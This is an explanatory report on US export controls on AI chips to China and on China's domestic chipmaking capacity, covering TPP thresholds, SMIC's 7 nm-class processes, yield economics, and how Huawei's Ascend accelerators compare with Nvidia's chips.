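# Smuggled AI chips and the limits of China's own chip production

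## AI accelerators, the US restrictions on them, and how their power is compared

The United States restricts the sale of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Companies have needed a licence for such sales since October 2022, and until January 2026 the government refused licences for the strongest chips by default. These chips are AI accelerators, processors built for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. China produces ordinary chips in great volume and some fairly advanced ones, but its leading designer, Huawei, supplies far fewer accelerators than Nvidia, and they are weaker. Chinese buyers have met part of the shortfall with Nvidia chips that intermediaries smuggled in through third countries. Nobody knows the exact size of the shortfall or the smuggling, but analysts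 usually estimate both in a unit called the H100-equivalent.

### Inside an accelerator

The word "chip" can mean a bare piece of processed silicon, called a die, or the finished package that goes into a server. An accelerator package holds several dies. The logic dies do the calculating, using many small arithmetic units that repeatedly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. A neural network consists almost entirely of that operation. A logic die's speed depends on how many of these units fit on it, which depends on the die's area and the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology that determines how densely a factory can pack transistors.

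A logic die can be at most about 850 square millimetres, according to the research group Epoch AI. To get more computing power in one package, designers therefore place two or more dies side by side, as Nvidia does in its Blackwell generation.

Stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit next to the logic dies. HBM holds the numbers that the logic dies are working on, chiefly the model's parameters, which are the values it learned in training. A logic die does no work while it waits for data, so the connection between the logic dies and the memory matters as much as the amount of memory. This connection needs thousands of fine wires, too many and too close together for an ordinary circuit board, so they run through an interposer. The interposer is usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring and no transistors, and the logic dies and memory stacks sit on top of it.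 Blackwell has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. A manufacturer that runs short of HBM cannot finish its accelerators, even if it has plenty of logic dies.

Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than one accelerator can provide. A very large training run takes roughly 10²⁶ operations. The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a large cluster achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the run would take a single H100 some 8,000 years and 30,000 of them a little over three months. Epoch AI also estimates that training frontier models, the most capable of their day, requires tens of thousands of chips. The chips must exchange results throughout the run, and they spend more time idle as their number grows, so doubling the number does not quite double the speed.

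Running a finished model, called inference, takes fewer chips per copy than training does, but a service with millions of users runs many copies at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes at least thirteen of them.

### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

To restrict powerful chips and leave the rest alone, US officials needed a number. Since October 2023 they have used total processing performance, or TPP. The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023); the bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. It reads:

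TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each such step as two operations. Data sheets already count this way, so in practice the score is the data-sheet speed multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Halving the bit length typically doubles the speed, so the score stays about the same. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

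For the H100, the peak is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At 16 bits the speed is about 989 trillion operations per second, and 989 × 16 gives the same result. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zero and the chip skips them, but BIS does not count those speeds.

A chip's power in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its TPP divided by the H100's. Epoch AI gives Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the company's strongest accelerator of 2026, a peak of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 8,000, compared with the H100's 15,800, which makes it worth about 0.51 H100e. 100,000 of these chips equal roughly 51,000 H100e. Analysts can use this unit to add domestic, licensed and smuggled chips of different models into one total, whereas a simple count would treat an Ascend and an H100 as equal.

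The conversion considers only peak arithmetic, so it leaves out other factors such as memory speed. Huawei designed the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic die, and both rate at half an H100. But the 950DT moves data to and from memory at 4 terabytes per second, and the 950PR at 1.6. This difference matters little while a model processes a user's prompt, which is heavy on arithmetic, but a good deal while it generates the answer, because the chip must then fetch the parameters from memory repeatedly.

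TPP also does not measure the speed of the links between chips, which large training runs depend on, or the quality of the software that keeps the arithmetic units supplied with work. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software, CANN, far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and thinks that Ascend chips probably deliver less in use than their H100e rating implies. An H100e total is best read as an upper bound on what a stock of chips can do, and Chinese-made chips probably fall well short of it.

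### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The US government imposed the first restrictions by letter. In the late summer of 2022, Nvidia and its American rival AMD disclosed that they now needed licences to send their top accelerators, among them Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), whose chip provisions took effect on 21 October. BIS said it would review most licence applications under a "presumption of denial". The rule also restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment.

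*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) gives the two parts of the chip test as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second to other chips. The first part is a TPP of 4,800 in today's terms. The A100 only just met both, at 312 trillion operations and 600 gigabytes per second. Although TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, the United States claims jurisdiction over them under what BIS calls a foreign direct product rule. The rule covers foreign-made chips if they derive from certain American technology or software, or come from a plant that does.

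A chip needed a licence only if it met both parts of the test, so Nvidia built two models for China with slower links between chips. These models, the A800 and the H800, performed AI calculations as fast as the A100 and H100, but their link speed was cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Within the year, BIS concluded that chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted.

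The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November of that year, closed this route. BIS dropped the link-speed test and introduced TPP together with a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. (Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.) The density test was there to stop buyers from assembling a restricted amount of computing power out of many small chips. The rule sorts chips meant for data centres into two tiers:

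- The upper tier takes in any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92. Applications to sell these to China faced a presumption of denial.
- The lower tier takes in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters could ship these after notifying BIS, which gave itself 25 days to object.

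BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, because it had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

Nvidia also designed a chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 therefore fell outside both tiers. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic throughput but faster memory (4 terabytes per second against 3.35), which makes it poor for training but rather good for inference.

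On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory or link speed. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. The government had reversed itself by mid-July, when Nvidia announced that it had received assurances that licences would be granted.

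In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader framework to govern the spread of advanced models and large chip clusters worldwide. The Trump administration withdrew it in May because it worried the framework would hinder American innovation and complicate diplomacy with partner countries, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide for exporters by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

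The largest loosening came on 8 December 2025, when, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, and that AMD could sell its MI325X on the same terms. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP of 15,800, more than six times that of the H20.

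The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a regulation five weeks later. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Under the rule, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and that the computing power it ships there in a given product will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. Military and weapons users may not receive the chips or access them remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before export.

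The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip, as does a seller who wants to ship directly from Taiwan. Chips bound for China must therefore enter the United States first, and a presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25 per cent tariff on them when they do.

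| Chip | Designer | TPP | H100e | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,370 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| A100 (80 GB) | Nvidia | 4,990 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | 8,000 | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3.35 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| MI325X | AMD | 20,900 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 54,000 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Of the American chips in the table, only the B300, from the Blackwell generation, exceeds the January 2026 limits. The MI325X is just below both limits, which suggests that BIS based them on that chip.

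### What the controls are for, and what China says about them

BIS declared a military purpose for the 2022 restrictions, saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and decisions, improve the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. The 2023 rule added a list of battlefield uses for AI, including automatic target recognition and cyber attacks.

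An older export control would have barred sales to the Chinese military and let other customers buy. BIS argued that this no longer worked, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately removes the barriers between civilian and defence research, and a seller often cannot tell where a chip will end up. The agency therefore restricts the chips themselves and focuses less on the buyer, which also burdens civilian users. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a brief by an American research organisation that is critical of Chinese purchasing, acknowledges that China needs the same hardware for commercial and medical purposes.

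The restrictions also had a broader aim than the military one. Kendler cited Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who wanted the United States to stop settling for a relative advantage in such technologies and keep "as large of a lead as possible". The January 2026 rule has a much more modest goal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes its conditions as a way to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. In a BIS press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the H200 sales on the ground that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Those sales are hard to reconcile with seeking the largest possible lead, because the H200 can do twice the arithmetic of China's best chip.

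China rejects the security argument. In December 2022 its commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and obstructing normal trade in chips, and China opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions. Chinese officials have said the real goal of the restrictions is to hold back China's technological development, and Sullivan's wording makes that charge hard to dismiss.

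Beijing did not fully welcome the change of course either. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited a remark by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, that China was "rejecting" the H200. This is a US official's account of Chinese policy, but a government trying to build up Huawei would have reason to keep its companies from depending on Nvidia again.

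## What China's chip factories make well, and where they stop

To replace Nvidia in China, Huawei will need Chinese factories to make its chips, but most of those factories make simpler ones. Chip production falls roughly into three tiers. Chips made on mature nodes (28 nm and older) go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment. The middle tier covers logic chips from 14 nm to the 7 nm and 5 nm classes, including Huawei's phone processors and accelerators. The leading edge is now 3 nm and below. China makes mid-tier chips slowly and at high cost, and makes no leading-edge chips.

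The nanometre figures no longer measure any particular part of a chip, so engineers compare processes by density, the number of transistors per square millimetre.

### Mature nodes

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry, a business that makes chips to other companies' designs. Foundries make many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC could process the equivalent of 1.116 million 8-inch wafers a month and used 97.3 per cent of that capacity, according to World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. Most of its revenue comes from 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, and its capacity measured in those is about 500,000 a month.

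The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports that SMIC had record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from China. Consumer electronics brought in 40.6 per cent and smartphones only 14.3 per cent. Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry, had sales of $987 million. Feng quotes Hua Hong's chairman on tight supply of some of the company's products, which include microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips, in *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*.

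AI has driven much of this growth, mostly through demand for simpler parts than accelerators. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed a surge in the second quarter largely to power-management chips, components for optical links and other supporting parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Global Times' *China’s semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* reports that China's exports of integrated circuits rose 99.1 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026. That is not far above the 90 per cent growth in world chip sales that the industry's statistics body expects this year, much of which comes from higher memory prices.

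SMIC's share of the world foundry market barely changed between 2022, when it was 5.3 per cent, and the second quarter of 2026, when it was 5.4 per cent, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce that Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, cites in UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*. SMIC's sales grew by almost half between 2023 and 2025, but the world market grew about as fast, mainly in the advanced chips that AI requires. SMIC's share by revenue also understates its share by volume, because mature wafers are cheap. SMIC's gross margin in the third quarter was 29.9 per cent, compared with more than 65 per cent at TSMC.

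Tung calculates that Chinese government subsidies to SMIC from 2018 to 2025 came to $2.72 billion, equal to 49 per cent of its operating profit. Tung, a Taiwanese official, has reason to stress that figure, but it comes from SMIC's own annual reports, and Tung acknowledges that the company would have made an operating profit without subsidies in 2021, 2022 and 2025. For mature chips, then, China has full factories, a large home market and a government willing to support its manufacturers through bad years.

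### Reaching 7 nm without EUV

A factory prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The wavelength of the light limits how closely it can print lines. Engineers measure the spacing as pitch, the distance from one line to the next, and the smallest half of a pitch that one exposure can print is:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can take in. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and immersion lithography, in which a film of water between lens and wafer raises the NA to 1.35. The theoretical limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm, which means a pitch of 72 nm. In practice, factories reach a pitch of about 80 nm.

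Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. In 2018 imec, a Belgian chip research centre, printed lines at a pitch of 32 nm with a single EUV exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block their sale to China, and no Chinese company has been able to buy one.

Chinese factories therefore print a coarse pattern and multiply it. imec described the method in 2017 for wiring at a 32 nm pitch, almost exactly the spacing of the finest wires on SMIC's newest process. It goes as follows:

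1. An immersion machine prints lines at a pitch of about 130 nm, which is easy in one exposure.
2. The factory coats the lines with a thin film that covers their tops and sides.
3. An etch removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves an upright strip, called a spacer, on each side of every line.
4. A second etch removes the original lines. Two strips now stand where each line stood, at a pitch of about 65 nm.
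5. The factory repeats steps 2 to 4 with the strips in place of the lines. Each original line has now produced four strips, about 32 nm apart.
6. The strips run unbroken across the chip, but a circuit needs short, separate wires. Further masks mark the places where the wires must stop. With immersion machines this takes three masks for a single layer, each with its own exposure and etch.
7. The factory etches the finished pattern into the insulating layer below as trenches and fills them with metal.

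This is self-aligned quadruple patterning. Skipping step 5 gives double patterning, which reaches a pitch of about 40 nm. The method is well established, since TSMC and Intel both made chips of this class without EUV. TSMC then moved to EUV, while SMIC has had to push the older machines further.

Each layer that needs several exposures takes extra work. At 7 nm, immersion alone takes 34 lithography steps and EUV alone takes 9, according to an ASML count reported by Semiconductor Engineering. In an example from imec, printing with single EUV exposures removed roughly 80 per cent of the process steps in an all-immersion method, saved days or weeks on each batch of wafers, and cut wafer cost by a little over 20 per cent. These figures date from before any factory used EUV in mass production, and ASML had a commercial interest in EUV, but it is not disputed that EUV reduces steps, time and cost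 at this node.

The extra steps also create defects. Every additional mask must line up with the pattern already on the wafer to within a few nanometres. A cut that is too short leaves two wires joined, and one that is too long can narrow the wire next to it. Even when imec made all the cuts with one EUV exposure in a test, the position of their ends varied by about 6 nm, against a tolerance of 8 nm. A factory that makes the cuts with three immersion masks can misalign any of the three.

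### SMIC's N+2 and N+3

SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+2 became famous in 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a chip made on it, the Kirin 9000S. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats the common description of N+2 as a close copy of TSMC's N7. N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030, which the analysis firm TechInsights took apart in December 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) places N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

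*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a later teardown by STEEL, a laboratory run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The laboratory cut through a Kirin 9030 and a cheap phone processor that TSMC had made on its N6 process. It found 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3 and 107.7 million on N6. SMIC has thus matched the density of a TSMC process that does use EUV. But N6 is several generations old. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P, which Epoch AI puts at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice the density of N+3.

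N+3's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, closer together than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors. The STEEL team warn against reading much into this, because those wires only connect transistors within a small block, and how many transistors a designer can use depends on all the wiring layers above. SMIC needed quadruple patterning for its finest layer, while TSMC's N6 uses double patterning for a pitch of about 40 nm. SMIC also increased density through layout, for example by placing the contact that switches a transistor directly above the transistor's working area, whereas N6 places it to one side.

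A dense chip can also be inefficient. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work while drawing 1 watt. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's core design and the rest from the manufacturing process, since newer nodes run at lower voltages and leave room for more transistors.

### Why large dies are harder

Chinese commentators often judge the industry as a whole. In Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, pointed to progress in mature nodes and in 14 nm and 7 nm production and said the gap with the frontier "is no longer wide". That is fair for mature chips. Whether China can make large AI chips as well depends mostly on yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work.

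The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die. A die of area A on a wafer with D defects per unit of area then has A × D defects on average, and the probability that it has none is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The logic dies in Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, measure about 665 mm², or 6.65 cm². At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, each die has 1.33 defects on average, and the yield is exp(−1.33), or 26 per cent. At the same defect density, the yield for the newer Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies is exp(−0.8), or 45 per cent. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so the table shows a range.

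| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at 0.1 defects/cm² | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget phone processor | 29 | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| Huawei Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 | 87% | 76% | 50% |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 | 67% | 45% | 14% |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 | 51% | 26% | 4% |

A factory with 0.5 defects per square centimetre could run a decent business in small chips but would throw away 96 per cent of its 910C dies. Good results with small chips are therefore weak evidence that a factory can make large ones well, even on the same production line.

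Fewer large dies also fit on each wafer. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 460 Kirin dies, 143 dies of 400 mm² or 80 dies of 665 mm². At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 350, 64 and 21 of them work, respectively. At that defect rate, making its dies 40 per cent smaller gives Huawei three times as many good dies per wafer and about 80 per cent more working silicon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the change to improve yield, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and the 950 relies much more on SMIC.

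The model somewhat underestimates the share of accelerators that are usable. Defects tend to cluster, so more dies are free of them than the model predicts. An accelerator also contains many identical arithmetic units, so a designer can switch off a faulty one and sell a slightly slower chip. Both effects also increase the share of Nvidia's chips that are usable.

A factory's defect density on mature chips carries over to advanced chips even less well than the table implies. Mature chips need little or no multiple patterning, so years of making them give a factory little practice at aligning three cutting masks on a layer of 32 nm wiring. Profits, trained staff and the habits of running a clean factory do carry over. They don't fix the poor yields on SMIC's advanced lines, but they help the company keep paying for those lines in the meantime.

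### How many advanced wafers

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put the whole country's capacity at less than 20,000, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The sources said the aim was 100,000 within one to two years, with a further 500,000 by 2030.

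The estimates may differ partly because Nikkei described output, while Patel and colleagues described capacity, which a factory need not fill. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for everything at 22 nm and below, and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. If that is right, 45,000 for 7 nm alone looks high. On either estimate, advanced wafers are a small part of what SMIC can make. By area, 60,000 a month would be about 12 per cent of its total capacity, and 20,000 about 4 per cent.

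Even so, a few thousand wafers a month can yield a million Ascend 950s if defect density is low. Each chip needs two logic dies, so a million chips take about 2,600 wafers a month at 0.2 defects per square centimetre and 8,600 at 0.5. At the higher defect density, a million 910Cs would take 57,000, nearly all the capacity that Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC will have in 2026. They expected SMIC to have enough capacity for Huawei by the end of 2025, with memory as the tighter limit.

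However, Huawei's accelerators have to share those wafers with other chips. In 2025 SMIC gave them a fairly small part of its capacity, according to Patel and colleagues, because small phone processors made better business sense. Competition for that capacity has since grown, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), which describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design.

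Other factories may eventually ease the demand on SMIC. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong's group, and the STEEL team says the government directed it to do so. Huawei is also building its own plants. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues cited reports that plants they believe Huawei owns could together outproduce SMIC by 2026. That had not happened by August 2026, when SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic.

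Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. A manufacturer that wants to finish 10,000 wafers a month must therefore keep 80,000 in progress, while TSMC would need 30,000. Chips that SMIC starts in May reach customers the following January, and engineers who change an early step wait just as long to see the effect on a finished accelerator.

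China can obtain many of the machines this work requires. Patel and colleagues note that ASML's older NXT:1980 immersion scanners, which the Netherlands still allows into China, can make 7 nm-class logic if the owner accepts low speed and yield. China has also begun to produce its own immersion machines, so far for limited commercial use (Li, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, July 2026).

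### Going beyond the 5 nm class

SMIC can still increase transistor density somewhat with DUV. The STEEL team outline a possible N+4 process with 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about level with TSMC's N5, and an N+5 with 163.6 million. N+4 would require SMIC to extend quadruple patterning to at least one more wiring layer, and N+5 would require it to move the power wiring to the back of the chip. Each change is feasible on its own, but together they add cost and leave less margin for error. TSMC will also keep improving, and Epoch AI expects its chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

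An EUV machine would remove the need for most of this patterning, and China has a large state programme to build one. Engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had produced no working chips when Reuters reported on it. The team includes former ASML engineers and has used parts from older machines. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic (Jacobs, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*).

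In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says is 90 per cent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports an output of about 15 watts. In 2018, imec's benchmark for exposing enough wafers per hour was 250 watts. At 15 watts, delivering the same dose would take about seventeen times as long. The company says the source has run continuously for more than 100 hours, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, but a factory runs its machines day and night for years. Staff at the exhibition expected mass production in three to five years.

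Outside specialists are more doubtful. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University in Seoul, says that a one-off demonstration is possible but that a machine for high-volume production within ten years is unlikely. The light source is only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components, and the mirrors may be even harder to make. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make and align them. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn recalls that China announced a less advanced lithography machine some years ago and says he has not yet heard of it being used in mass production. South Korea's chip industry competes with China's, which may influence his view, but China's dates still deserve some skepticism because its engineers have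 not yet shown a working chip made with an EUV machine.

Huawei's second plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to bond one layer of logic on top of another, so that two layers of 5–7 nm-class transistors fit in the area of one. The first phone with such a chip, the Mate 90 Pro Max, appeared in October 2026, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), another iXBT report. Phone chips are easier to stack than larger chips because both layers have to work, and a small die is less likely to have a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of 137 mm² dies work, so about half of all two-layer stacks do. At the same defect density, 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies work and only about 1 per cent of the stacks do, before any losses in the bonding itself. Huawei does not plan to stack the logic of an Ascend chip until 2030.

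## How Huawei's Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's

How far Huawei trails Nvidia depends a good deal on the measure. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, but it reads its memory slightly faster and has nearly twice as much of it.

The table gives peak speeds for floating-point arithmetic in petaflops (1,000 trillion operations per second). The Ascend figures are Huawei's own, mostly as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

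| Chip | Year | 8-bit petaflops | 4-bit petaflops | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 | 7 nm class, TSMC and SMIC |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 | SMIC N+3 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.98 | – | 80 | 3.35 | TSMC 5 nm class |
| H200 | 2024 | 1.98 | – | 141 | 4.8 | TSMC 5 nm class |
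| B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8.0 | TSMC 5 nm class |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | TSMC N3P (3 nm class) |

The Ascend 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode. At 16 bits, a system of 384 of these chips delivers 300 petaflops, according to a speech by one of Huawei's rotating chairmen (Xu 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). That is 0.78 petaflops per chip, compared with 0.99 for Nvidia's H100.

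The 950DT has a TPP, the performance measure in the US export rules, of 8,000, down from about 12,500 for its predecessor. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the export controls, McGuire takes this drop as a sign that Chinese factories are struggling to make strong AI chips in quantity. But TPP fell by only 36 per cent while Huawei cut the area of the logic dies by 40 per cent, so the drop came from putting less silicon into each chip, not from a worse design.

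### Arithmetic and memory

Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 4 bits and 4.5 times as fast at 8 bits. The gap is wider at 4 bits because switching from 8 bits to 4 triples the B300's speed but only doubles the 950DT's. The B300 also has twice the memory and twice the memory bandwidth. Rubin, which Nvidia planned to start shipping in late 2026, is 17.5 times as fast as the 950DT at either precision and has 5.5 times the memory bandwidth.

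A simple model shows when each figure matters. Suppose a language model stores each parameter in one byte. To produce the next token (a word or piece of a word) for one user, the chip fetches each parameter once and does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. If it serves *b* users at once, it still fetches each parameter only once but does 2*b* operations. Fetching and calculating overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

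time per parameter = the larger of (1 ÷ bandwidth) and (2*b* ÷ arithmetic speed)

The 950DT spends as long reading memory as computing at 125 users, and the H100 does so at about 295. Below 125 users, memory speed limits both chips, and the 950DT is 19 per cent faster. The H100 overtakes it at about 150 users and is twice as fast from 295 upwards. This calculation leaves out the data that a chip stores on each user's conversation and must reread for every token. Rereading it adds to the memory traffic, which favours the 950DT.

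Engineers call this stage of inference decode. In the stage before it, prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the user's prompt together, as if *b* were very large, so arithmetic speed determines how long this stage takes. The same is true of most of the work in training. Huawei accordingly sells the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training.

Published test results only roughly match the specifications. McGuire cites researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who found that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its specified computing power is about 80 per cent of the H100's. DeepSeek has since released figures for the 950DT running its V4.1 Flash model. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that each card generates about 6,800 tokens per second, around 30 per cent of what Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, achieves at the same response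 speed. In prefill, the 950DT processes 26,030 tokens per second, compared with 77,740 for the Blackwell chip.

The 950DT reached about a third of the GB200's speed in both prefill and decode. It should do much better in decode, because it has half the GB200's memory bandwidth but only about a fifth of its 8-bit arithmetic throughput. DeepSeek puts the 950DT's overall inference performance at 30 to 40 per cent of a B200, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. The same article cites Chinese press comparisons that place the 950DT slightly above the H200. I would rely more on DeepSeek's own comparison, because the press compared DeepSeek's results with Nvidia's published ones, which may come from different models and settings.

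### Performance per dollar

Huawei's chips used to look like better value than their speed suggested. Assuming prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Epoch AI found that the B300 provided 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

The actual price is much higher than Epoch AI assumed. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) converts this to $37,255. Quotes had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, so the July price was roughly $25,000 to $31,000, which was also above Epoch AI's assumption.

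| Chip and price | 4-bit teraflops per dollar | B300's lead | Bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) | B300's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 0.34 | – | 0.20 | – |
| 950DT at $20,000 (assumed) | 0.10 | 3.4× | 0.20 | none |
| 950DT at $37,255 | 0.054 | 6.3× | 0.11 | 1.9× |
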